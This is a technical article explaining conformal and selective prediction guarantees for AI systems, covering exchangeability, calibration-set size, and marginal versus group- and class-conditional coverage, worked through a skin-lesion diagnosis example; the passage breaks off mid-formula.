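# Conformal and selective-prediction guarantees: what can and cannot be promised about the reliability of AI systems

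## What a statistical guarantee about an AI system promises

Conformal prediction and selective prediction are statistical methods that limit how often a machine-learning system errs. In conformal prediction, the system gives a set of candidate answers instead of one, and its operator chooses in advance how often that set should contain the true answer. In selective prediction, the system may decline to answer, and the operator limits the share of errors among the answers the system does give. Both methods need the system's outputs, some cases with known answers, and an assumption about how those cases relate to future ones, but they don't require any knowledge of how the system works inside.

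Suppose a classifier gives each photograph of a skin lesion a score for each of ten diagnoses. The classifier is a model, meaning a program fitted to past data. The true diagnosis is the photograph's label. A clinic has 999 past photographs with confirmed labels, none of which the developers used in training. It wants a list of possible diagnoses for each new patient, and it wants the list to contain the true one at least 90% of the time.

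Suppose the supplier claims that this system's list includes the true diagnosis in at least 90% of cases. This is a claim about frequency, so it allows some errors. Among 1,000 new patients, it allows about 100 lists to miss the true diagnosis, so a doctor who finds one such list has almost no evidence against the claim. Two hundred misses would be strong evidence against it, because chance alone seldom moves the count by more than about 30. If the supplier also claims that the system is never wrong, a single error refutes that claim, and no run of correct answers can prove it, because the next case may be an exception.

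Both claims can also be true and worthless. Coverage is how often the prediction set (here, the list of diagnoses) contains the true answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set listing every possible label achieves coverage trivially. Similarly, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) observes that a system that rejects every case makes no errors. A reliability figure therefore needs a second number, such as the average length of the list or the share of cases the system answers.

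### The four parts of a guarantee

In symbols, the clinic's guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. X is the new photograph, Y its true diagnosis, C(X) the list, and α the target miss rate, in this case 10%. The formula is short enough to hide most of what the clinic needs to know. Four things have to be settled before anyone can check it:

- The event promised. Here it is that the true diagnosis appears somewhere on the list. The top entry may be wrong, and the list may be too long to be of use.
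- The cases it averages over. The formula lumps all patients together, which makes it a marginal guarantee. If coverage is 95% for four fifths of the patients and 70% for the remaining fifth, the average is still 90%. A conditional guarantee would hold within a named group.
- What counts as random. The new patient does, and so do the 999 past patients who happened to supply the comparison cases.
- The assumptions. They appear nowhere in the formula, and the 90% means nothing without them.

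### Exchangeability

The 999 past cases form the calibration set. The clinic uses these labelled cases, which were kept out of training, to compute the threshold for including a diagnosis on the list. The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases were equally likely to have come in any order.

Suppose ten cards numbered 1 to 10 are shuffled, nine are dealt face up and the tenth is left face down. Before the deal, every card is equally likely to end up last, so the chance that the last card is a 9 or lower is 90%. This calculation assumes only that the shuffle was fair. Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to the clinic's photographs. Each past case gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true diagnosis fits the photograph according to the model. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 999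 past ones and no scores tie, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest.

Most work in machine learning makes the stronger assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same unchanging source. The cards are not i.i.d., because anyone who has seen nine of them can name the tenth. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, gives a random ordering of the numbers 1 to N as an example of data that are exchangeable but do not look i.i.d. at all. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, treat i.i.d. data and draws without replacement as two special cases of exchangeability. The training data do not need to be exchangeable with the later cases.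 The developers may have trained the skin classifier on photographs from another continent, and the guarantee still holds as long as the clinic's calibration cases and new patients are exchangeable with each other.

If the face-down card instead comes from a pack numbered 11 to 20, it is always the highest, and the 90% chance falls to zero. Something similar happened in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), an evaluation of five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On test cases from the original data set, four of the five models met a 90% coverage target, with coverage between 91.8% and 98.4%. On a second cohort, taken from the hospital database MIMIC-IV, coverage for all five fell to between 20.6% and 24.7%. The paper correctly attributes the drop to a lack of exchangeability between the two sources rather than a fault in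 the method, but a clinic that had relied on the 90% figure would have been just as badly off in either case.

The fifth model, a logistic regression, reached only 80.3% on the original data. The paper's explanation, that poorly calibrated probabilities spoiled the scores, is less convincing here. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds even for uninformative scores, which make the sets useless but don't lower their coverage. Chance is a more likely cause. The five reported shares all match whole numbers out of 61, so the test set may have been as small as 61 examples, in which case 80.3% would mean twelve misses when about six were expected.

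### The draw of the calibration set

The usual guarantee averages over two sources of chance, the new patient and the calibration set. But the clinic draws one calibration set and uses it for years. An unlucky draw can leave the clinic with poor coverage even though the average over all possible draws stays at 90%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the guarantee's clinical relevance for this reason.

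How far an unlucky draw can lower coverage depends on the size of the calibration set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of long-run coverage across calibration sets. With n calibration cases, it is a Beta distribution with parameters m and n − m + 1, where m is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the clinic had only nine past cases. Then m = 9, and the probability that coverage falls below c is c⁹. The average is still 90%, but about 13% of such calibration sets (0.8⁹) give coverage under 80%. With 999 cases, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), which has a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. Nearly all calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%, though almost half give less than 90%.

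A stricter kind of guarantee addresses this by stating that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − α. Here α is the allowed share of patients who are not covered, and δ is the allowed probability that an unlucky calibration set leaves the whole installation with lower coverage than its documentation states. With δ = 10%, the clinic's threshold supports a claim of about 88.8% coverage. To claim the full 90% with the same confidence, the clinic would have to set a slightly more cautious threshold and accept longer lists.

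The clinic also has to choose α before it sees the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a method with a 99% target that returns seven diagnoses, a list too broad to act on. A doctor will want to lower the target for that patient until the list is short. In the ordinary form of the method, doing so voids the guarantee, for the same reason that a scientist may not pick the significance level after looking at the results.

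### Test accuracy and calibrated probabilities

Developers usually report test accuracy instead. Suppose the classifier's top diagnosis was right for 820 of 1,000 test photographs. Its accuracy on those photographs is 82%, which is also an estimate of its accuracy on future ones. A statistician can add a margin of error, roughly 80% to 84%, and the result is also a guarantee, with its own event and its own assumption that future patients resemble the tested ones. But the clinic cannot choose the accuracy, whereas with prediction sets it chooses the 90% and the length of the list varies. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates note that a model that fits the data poorly produces large sets, which can be infinite when the answer is a number. The method does not improve the model's own ranking of the diagnoses.

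Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated if 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated model can still be nearly useless. If 5% of the clinic's patients have melanoma, a program that reports "5%" for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which patients have it.

A similar gap appears when language models judge their own ability. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. One trained version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions, and by the paper's measure it could solve 81.8%. These totals nearly match, yet only 79.0% of the individual decisions were right. The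 paper also reports that modern language models tend to overestimate what they can solve without such training. A model's stated confidence can be used to build a guarantee, but it is not a guarantee by itself.

Fully calibrated probabilities would ensure coverage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) explains that, with such probabilities, if diagnoses are added to a list from most to least likely until their probabilities sum to 90%, the list will contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. The paper adds that full calibration is often too strong a condition to hold in practice.

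Calibration is also hard to certify. For yes-or-no labels, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a model's scores vary continuously, no upper limit on its calibration error that holds for every data distribution can shrink towards zero as the sample grows. One can certify a coarser measure, which groups the scores into bins and compares averages within each bin. With 999 cases and δ = 5%, the certified limit is the measured value plus about 0.08. This measure can still mislead. In one example from the textbook, the binned error is close to zero while the true calibration error is one half. Coverage avoids the difficulty because it fixes only one frequency over all cases, whereas calibration requires the right frequency at every value the model reports.

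### Origins, and two meanings of "coverage"

Selective prediction is older than conformal prediction. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and derived the rule that makes the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Both papers assume that the underlying probabilities are known. Conformal prediction grew out of discussions between Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vapnik and Vladimir Vovk at Royal Holloway in the summer of 1996. Vovk thinks it was perhaps first announced publicly in Gammerman's inaugural lecture of December 1997, now online as *Machine Learning* (2025). Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, attached an "incertitude"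 to each prediction. A prediction with an incertitude of 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of failing. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the mathematics in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the book. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave selective prediction its modern form when they dropped the requirement of known probabilities and asked which combinations of error rate and answering rate a system can guarantee with probability 1 − δ. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to deep networks, with an error rate that the user sets.

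Because of these separate histories, "coverage" has two meanings. El-Yaniv and Wiener use it for the share of cases that the system accepts. If the skin classifier gives a single diagnosis to 600 of 1,000 patients and refers the other 400 to a dermatologist, its coverage in their sense is 60%, however many of the 600 diagnoses are wrong. From here on, we use "coverage" only in the conformal sense. We call the share of cases answered the answer rate, and the share of those answers that are wrong the selective error rate. "Calibration" can be confusing too, because a calibration set is used to compute a threshold, which does not by itself make the model's probabilities calibrated.

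## Prediction sets and the coverage they guarantee

The clinic can produce its lists with split conformal prediction, the most common form of the method. The name refers to a split in the data: some cases train the model, and others set the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and others. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) for diagnosis y and photograph x. A simple choice for a classifier is one minus the probability that the model gives to y, so a diagnosis with a probability of 0.70 scores 0.30.
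2. Compute the score of the true diagnosis for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "rounded up".
4. For a new photograph, score all ten diagnoses and list every one whose score is q or lower.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, k is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.86, a diagnosis goes on the list when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.14. For one patient, the model gives 0.46 to an ordinary mole, 0.27 to melanoma and 0.15 to seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The other seven diagnoses share the remaining 0.12, so only the first three go on the list. They include melanoma, which the model's top answer alone would have left out.

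The clinic computes the threshold once, but the length of the list varies from patient to patient. If the model gives the diagnosis "mole" a probability of 0.97, the list has one entry. If no diagnosis reaches 0.14, the list is empty. An empty list is always a miss, and the guarantee already accounts for these misses. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, notes that empty sets are common only when the target miss rate α is higher than it needs to be, since a small α leaves little room for them. The clinic can add the top diagnosis to every empty list without lowering the coverage.

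### Why the coverage holds

The list contains every diagnosis that scores q or lower, so it contains the true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis's score, S, is at most q. The clinic doesn't know S when the list is made, but the proof uses only its rank.

The same formula scores every case, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. As with the shuffled cards, S is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, provided that no scores tie. S is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first k places. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), and k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so

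1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 20 calibration cases, for example, k is 19 and the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%.

The "+ 1" in the formula for k matters most when there are few cases. Without it, the clinic would set a threshold that covers 90% of its calibration cases. With 20 cases, this is the 18th smallest score, which gives coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the correction easier to understand in another proof, where they count the new case as a miss in advance. Of the clinic's 999 calibration scores, 99 lie above the threshold. Adding one more miss for the new patient makes 100 out of 1,000, which is the 10% allowed.

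Ties between scores can raise the coverage but never lower it, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound can fail. Suppose the supplier's program reports only its top diagnosis, without probabilities. The clinic can still use a score of 0 for the top diagnosis and 1 for the other nine. If the program is right 82% of the time, about 820 of the 999 calibration scores are 0 and the 900th smallest is 1. Every list then contains all ten diagnoses, so the coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest breaking the ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise to each score. This brings the coverage back to 90% but helps the clinic little, because a typical list then contains the top diagnosis and about four others picked at random.

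The proof requires the clinic to fix the score before looking at the calibration cases. If the clinic calibrated on the model's training photographs, the scores would usually be too low, and so would the threshold, because a model usually fits those photographs better than new ones. A less obvious mistake is to compare two models on the calibration set, keep the one with fewer errors, and then compute the threshold from the same cases. The choice of model then depends on the calibration cases but not on the new patient, so their scores are no longer exchangeable. The clinic should use other data to choose the model.

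An older version of the method, full conformal prediction, does not need to set cases aside. For each candidate diagnosis, it adds the new photograph to the training data with that diagnosis, retrains the model, and checks how well the diagnosis fits compared with the other cases. It makes better use of scarce data, but the clinic would have to train its model ten times for each patient.

The things that n counts must also be exchangeable with each other. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, faced this problem with a model that predicts the radiation dose in each voxel, a small cube of the patient's body. The patients are plausibly exchangeable but the individual voxels are not, so pooling the voxels of all the calibration patients would give an enormous n to which the guarantee would not apply. Brodeur and colleagues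 therefore gave each patient a single score. One version used the patient's largest error in any voxel. With that score, the predicted dose plus or minus q gives a range for each voxel, and with probability at least 1 − α all of the patient's ranges contain the true dose at once. The second version used a chosen quantile of the patient's errors and guaranteed coverage for only a set fraction of the voxels. In tests on head-and-neck cases, both versions had coverage consistent with the target, but the first gave very wide ranges and the second much narrower ones. The skin clinic faces the same choice of unit if it has several photographs of some patients.

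### Coverage and set size

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. If the scores are random noise, as in an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, each of the ten diagnoses has a 90% chance of scoring below the threshold, so the list is a random selection with nine entries on average.

The clinic could even achieve 90% coverage without a model. Suppose it rolls a ten-sided die for each patient, lists all ten diagnoses on a roll of 1 to 9, and lists none on a 10. The list then contains the true diagnosis exactly 90% of the time. This rule satisfies both the lower and upper bounds, because they limit only how often the list contains the true diagnosis, not how long the list is.

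Reports of coverage therefore have to include set size. A fixed list of the most common labels is a harder baseline to beat than random sets. If the five most common diagnoses account for 90% of a clinic's patients, giving every patient the same list of those five reaches 90% coverage. A classifier whose lists average six diagnoses at the same coverage is worse than that fixed list.

Boman goes further and argues that comparisons of scores don't need to report coverage. If the procedure is correct, coverage can differ from the target only by chance or through a programming error, so scores should be compared by mean set size. This is reasonable for benchmarks, where researchers split one data set at random and so know that the cases are exchangeable. The clinic doesn't know this about its future patients, so it needs both coverage and mean set size.

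Mean set size also falls as the target miss rate α rises. To compare scores fairly, Boman averages the set size over values of α from close to zero up to the model's own error rate, since few users would want a set that misses more often than the model's top answer does. For a classifier with 82% accuracy, the range ends at 18%. Boman also proposes a simpler measure, the set size when α is half the model's error rate, so α would be 9% for this classifier.

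The average set size can hide how much sizes vary, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting how often each size occurs. They generally prefer a wide spread, since a good procedure gives short lists for easy cases and long ones for hard cases. But the ten-sided die produces the widest spread possible, with lists of either ten or zero, even though its lists don't depend on the photograph. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the plot as a first step, and advise checking that the long lists go to the hard cases.

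The choice of score can change the lists a great deal, even with the same model. The score in step 1 uses only a diagnosis's own probability. A method called adaptive prediction sets adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the one being scored. For the patient above, a mole scores 0.46, melanoma 0.73 and seborrhoeic keratosis 0.88. The clinic computes the threshold for these totals from its calibration cases as before. A threshold of 0.90 would be enough if the probabilities were fully calibrated, but an overconfident model might need 0.97. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the score in step 1 gives the shortest lists on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

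### Coverage with one calibration set

With a single calibration set, the clinic's long-run coverage is a draw from the Beta distribution described above. Angelopoulos and Bates trace this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The derivation is short if the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution.

Each calibration score has a percentile, the share of all future patients whose true diagnosis would score no higher. For a randomly drawn patient, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold q is the k-th smallest calibration score, and its percentile is the share of future patients whose true diagnosis will be on the list. The clinic's coverage therefore has the same distribution as the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

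The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1), the figure from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the standard deviation is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). At α = 0.1, this is 3.0 percentage points for 99 calibration cases and 0.9 for 999.

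With 99 calibration cases, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. About nineteen in twenty calibration sets of that size give coverage between 83% and 95%, and about 6% give less than 85%. With 999 cases, fewer than one set in 100,000 gives less than 85%. Both clinics could truthfully advertise the same 90% marginal guarantee. If they measured their coverage on test cases, sampling error would add to this variation.

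*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to calculate the calibration set size needed to make sets that give low coverage acceptably rare. With a 90% target, about 1,500 cases give a 90% chance that coverage is above 89%. Halving the allowed shortfall, from 1 percentage point to 0.5, takes about four times as many. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which is sensible for a 90% target but not for much stricter ones.

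#### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The clinic can promise coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ by using the same procedure with a higher k.

Coverage falls below 1 − α exactly when at least k of the n random percentiles fall below 1 − α. Each one does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The clinic therefore needs the smallest k for which

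P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

For n = 999 and α = δ = 0.1, k is 912. The clinic uses the 912th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 900th, which raises its average coverage to 91.2%. With 99 cases, k is 94 and the average coverage is 94%. That is four points above the promised 90%, so the smaller clinic's lists are longer. With fewer than 22 cases, no k meets the guarantee. Even if the threshold is the highest of 21 scores, coverage falls below 90% with probability 0.9²¹, or about 11%, which exceeds δ.

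Other bounds avoid the Beta distribution. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) restates one from Vovk's 2012 paper: coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²). In the proof, the threshold can be far too low only if unusually many calibration scores are low. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the probability of that. Duchi also proves a sharper bound, using the fact that a frequency close to 0 or 1 varies less than one near a half.

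Here is what each method certifies for 999 cases and δ = 10%, if the clinic keeps its ordinary threshold:

| Target coverage | Hoeffding formula | Duchi's formula | Exact Beta calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| 99% | 95.6% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

At the 99% target, the Hoeffding formula allows for 4.4% misses, while the exact calculation allows for 1.4%. A computer can do the exact calculation, so there is little reason to use either formula for the ordinary method. The formulas are useful because their proofs extend to other methods, and Duchi adapts the argument to thresholds that vary with the features of the case.

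All these results need i.i.d. cases, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable ones. The pack of ten cards shows why. A 90% target sets the threshold at the highest of the first nine cards dealt, but those nine cards also determine the tenth. If the tenth is the 10, the chance of covering it is zero, and otherwise it is 100%. Coverage averages 90% over all deals, but one deal in ten leads to certain failure, however large the pack.

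Full conformal prediction can fail in a similar way even with i.i.d. cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, with probability close to α, the data lead to zero coverage of future cases. The score is deliberately artificial, and they expect the scores people use in practice to behave better. The split method has a guarantee of this kind for every score, but their result shows that the full method does not.

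### The strictest target that a calibration set supports

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. If α is below 1/(n + 1), the formula gives k = n + 1, but there are only n scores, so the procedure sets the threshold to infinity and lists every diagnosis. With 999 cases, 1/(n + 1) is 0.1%, so the clinic cannot promise more than 99.9% coverage without listing every diagnosis.

A better model does not help. Even if the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of 1 for all 999 calibration patients, it would still have to list all ten diagnoses for everyone at a target of 99.99%. This is because 999 cases without a mistake are too few to rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000, which would produce no misses in that many cases about 37% of the time.

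The stricter kind of guarantee needs more cases. Even with the highest calibration score as the threshold, coverage falls below 1 − α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring this down to δ. The smallest possible calibration sets are:

| Promised coverage | Marginal guarantee | Guarantee with δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,302 |
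| 99.99% | 9,999 | 23,025 |

These are minimums, and a clinic that uses the minimum number of cases depends heavily on one of them. At 99.9% with 999 cases, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. If that score comes from a mislabelled photograph, it may be as high as 0.9999, and almost every diagnosis will then appear on almost every list. The threshold can also be too low by chance. About 37% of such calibration sets give coverage below the promised 99.9%, and about 5% give coverage below 99.7%, which means more than three times the promised rate of misses.

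## Coverage on average and coverage for a particular case

Suppose one in ten of the clinic's patients has dark skin, and the developers trained the classifier mostly on photographs of light skin. The clinic uses one threshold for everybody. Its lists contain the true diagnosis for 95% of the patients with light skin and 45% of those with dark skin. The average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised.

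Out of 1,000 patients, the lists miss the true diagnosis for 45 of the 900 in the larger group and 55 of the 100 in the smaller one. More calibration cases would not help, because they only bring the average closer to 90%. The gap could be even wider, because the marginal guarantee allows a miss rate of up to α/p in a group that makes up a share p of the patients. With α = 10%, the lists can miss every diagnosis in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, provided that they miss none in the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, the predicted range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right for enough older patients to keep the average at 95%.

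### Coverage given X = x

A patient would rather have a guarantee for her own photograph. In symbols, this is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

The vertical bar means "given that". The photograph x is now fixed, and only the diagnosis and the calibration set are still random. "Almost every" allows exceptions as long as the chance of drawing any of them is zero.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) distinguishes eight kinds of guarantee. A guarantee can hold given the data used to build the sets, the object (here the photograph), the label, or any combination of these, or it can hold only on average. Split conformal prediction automatically gives a guarantee that allows for an unlucky calibration set. A guarantee for each label needs a small change to the method, and an exact guarantee for each object usually cannot be achieved.

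### Why no method can guarantee it for every patient

Barber and colleagues restate the central theorem, which they credit to Vovk and to a 2014 paper by Lei and Wasserman. It has five premises:

1. The calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution.
2. The guarantee holds whatever that distribution is.
3. It holds for a finite number of cases, n.
4. It holds for almost every x.
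5. No single x has a positive probability of turning up. Photographs meet this condition for practical purposes, since no two are identical.

When the answer is a number, the prediction sets therefore have infinite average length at almost every x. By the same reasoning, each of the clinic's ten diagnoses must be on the list with probability at least 1 − α, however badly it fits the photograph. At a 90% target, the lists therefore have at least nine entries on average.

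To see why, suppose some narrow kind of photograph turns up once in a million patients, and imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that every lesion in a photograph of this kind is a melanoma. The chance that even one of the 999 calibration cases is of this kind is below 0.1%, so the clinic's data would almost always look the same in both worlds. In the second world, the guarantee requires melanoma to be on the list for these photographs at least 90% of the time. Because the method relies on the clinic's data, it must list melanoma for them at least 89.9% of the time in our world too, even if the lesions are plainly harmless. With an even rarer kind of photograph, the 0.1% shrinks towards zero. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis and every other kind of photograph.

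The ten-sided die from the previous section meets the guarantee because it ignores the photograph. Its lists average nine entries, and the theorem shows that no method with this guarantee can average fewer.

#### Every group above a minimum size

A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 1 − α coverage within every group that makes up at least a share p of the population, including groups that nobody has thought of.

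There is an easy way to get it. If the overall miss rate is at most αp, then even if all the misses fall in one group of share p, the miss rate in that group is at most αp/p = α. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, it is enough to guarantee 99.5% overall. Barber and colleagues prove that, when no x repeats, essentially nothing better is possible. Let L(c) be the shortest average length that gives coverage c, for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Any method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least the smallest value of

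(1 − α)/(1 − tα) × L(1 − tαp), for t between 0 and 1.

At t = 1, this is the length needed for 99.5% coverage. Smaller values of t correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty set and make up for it with wider sets the rest of the time.

The width of the resulting intervals depends on how often large errors occur, though Barber and colleagues describe them as extremely wide. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is only 43% longer than a 95% one. If they follow a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, where large errors are much more common, it is more than three times as long. The need for data is harder to avoid, because covering every group that makes up at least 1% of cases at the clinic's 90% target requires an overall target of 99.9%, and that takes at least 999 calibration cases.

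#### Ways around the theorem

Each way around the theorem gives up one of its premises. Statisticians can assume that the distribution is smooth, so that similar photographs have similar probabilities for each diagnosis. This rules out the second world in the proof, but the guarantee then holds only for smooth distributions. It also usually fails to hold for a finite n, because coverage at each x only approaches the target as the number of cases grows. The clinic can't confirm the assumption from its data, because 999 cases would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million exception.

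The clinic could instead replace the photograph with a few coarse features, such as age band and sex. Each combination would then occur often, so the premise that no x repeats would no longer hold. It could also keep the photograph and guarantee coverage only for groups it names in advance, rather than for almost every x. Most practical methods take one of these two approaches.

### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

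The simplest method divides the calibration cases into groups that don't overlap and computes a threshold for each. Researchers call it Mondrian conformal prediction, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of rectangles. If the cases within a group are exchangeable, the proof for split conformal prediction applies within that group.

Suppose 899 of the clinic's calibration patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin. For the smaller group, k = ⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = 91, so its threshold is the 91st smallest of its 100 scores. Average coverage in this group is then 91/101, or 90.1%, instead of 45%. Coverage in a group this small still varies by several percentage points from one calibration set to another.

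Separate thresholds don't reduce the total number of misses. The larger group used to have 95% coverage, and its new, lower threshold brings it down to 90%. To avoid this, the clinic could give each patient whichever is higher, the group's threshold or the threshold for all patients. Out of 1,000 patients, the expected numbers of misses are approximately:

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Higher of the two |
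|---|---|---|---|
| 900 patients with light skin | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| 100 patients with dark skin | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 | 55 |

Under both alternatives, patients with dark skin get longer lists, because the model is worse at telling their possible diagnoses apart. To shorten those lists without losing coverage, the clinic would have to improve the model.

The amount of data limits the number of groups. Two sexes, five age bands, six skin types and four parts of the body make 240 groups, so 999 cases leave about four per group, fewer than the nine needed for a 90% target. With 22 cases per group, each group has 90% coverage at δ = 10%, but up to 24 of the 240 groups may still be expected to fall short. To keep the probability of any shortfall at 10%, the clinic can allow each group a 240th of that probability, which raises the minimum to 74 cases per group, or 17,760 in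 total.

A clinic that doesn't specify the right groups may never notice a gap in coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the evaluation of conditional coverage as a missing piece in practice, and comes with a software package for it, covmetrics.

#### Coverage for each diagnosis

The clinic may care most about patients with melanoma. Suppose they make up 5% of all patients and the lists include melanoma for only 60% of them. These misses add just two percentage points to the overall miss rate, so the clinic can still reach 90% coverage. A class-conditional guarantee rules out such low coverage for melanoma by requiring P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for each diagnosis y.

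The clinic doesn't know a new patient's diagnosis, so it compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with that diagnosis's own threshold. With 50 melanoma patients in the calibration set, the threshold for melanoma is the 46th smallest of their scores. If a new patient does have melanoma, the usual proof applies to her and those 50. If the threshold is 0.97, melanoma goes on the list whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 3%, so it will also be on the lists of many patients with harmless moles.

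The conflict between coverage and list length is sharpest in long-tailed classification, where a few classes are common and many are rare. Suppose a system for 1,000 diagnoses has 20,000 calibration cases, and 700 of the diagnoses have at most eight cases each and together account for 7% of patients. With a class-conditional target of 90%, those 700 diagnoses all have infinite thresholds, so every list includes all of them. With a single threshold, the lists can be short, but the system could leave all 700 off every list and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 97% of the remaining patients.

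The operator can pool the rare diagnoses and give them a common threshold. The guarantee then holds on average over the pool, but a single rare diagnosis may still have poor coverage. The operator can also aim for high average coverage over diagnoses, counting each equally however many patients have it. If the probabilities are known, ranking diagnoses by their probability divided by their overall frequency gives the shortest lists for this aim. A diagnosis with a probability of 2% that affects one patient in 10,000 then gets a value of 200, while an ordinary mole with a probability of 60% gets only 1.2 if half of all patients have one. A rare disease is then much more likely to be listed, but the most probable diagnosis may be left out.

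### Overlapping groups and chosen families

A patient may be under 30, have dark skin and have a lesion on her foot, and the clinic may want 90% coverage in each of these groups without splitting its data into every combination. Barber and colleagues extend the rule of taking the higher threshold by computing a slightly raised threshold for every group in a chosen family and giving each patient the highest one that applies to her. This guarantees the coverage in each group, but the sets may be too wide to be useful, and for some families the highest threshold may be impossible to compute efficiently.

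Whether useful sets are possible depends on how rich the family of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, the size of the largest collection of points from which the family can pick out every subset. One attractive family contains every group of "patients like this one", where a group is everyone whose features lie within some distance of a central point. With d features, its VC dimension is d + 1. Barber and colleagues show that once the VC dimension reaches 2n + 2, a guarantee for all exchangeable data can do no better than the easy method of setting a stricter overall target. With n = 999 cases, 1,999 features are enough to reach that threshold. A standard image network describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, so the clinic cannot use that description to make a useful promise of coverage among "similar" patients in general.

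#### Reweighting the patients

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, take an approach that treats groups and changes in the patient population alike. Exact coverage of 1 − α at every x is equivalent to the condition

E[w(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

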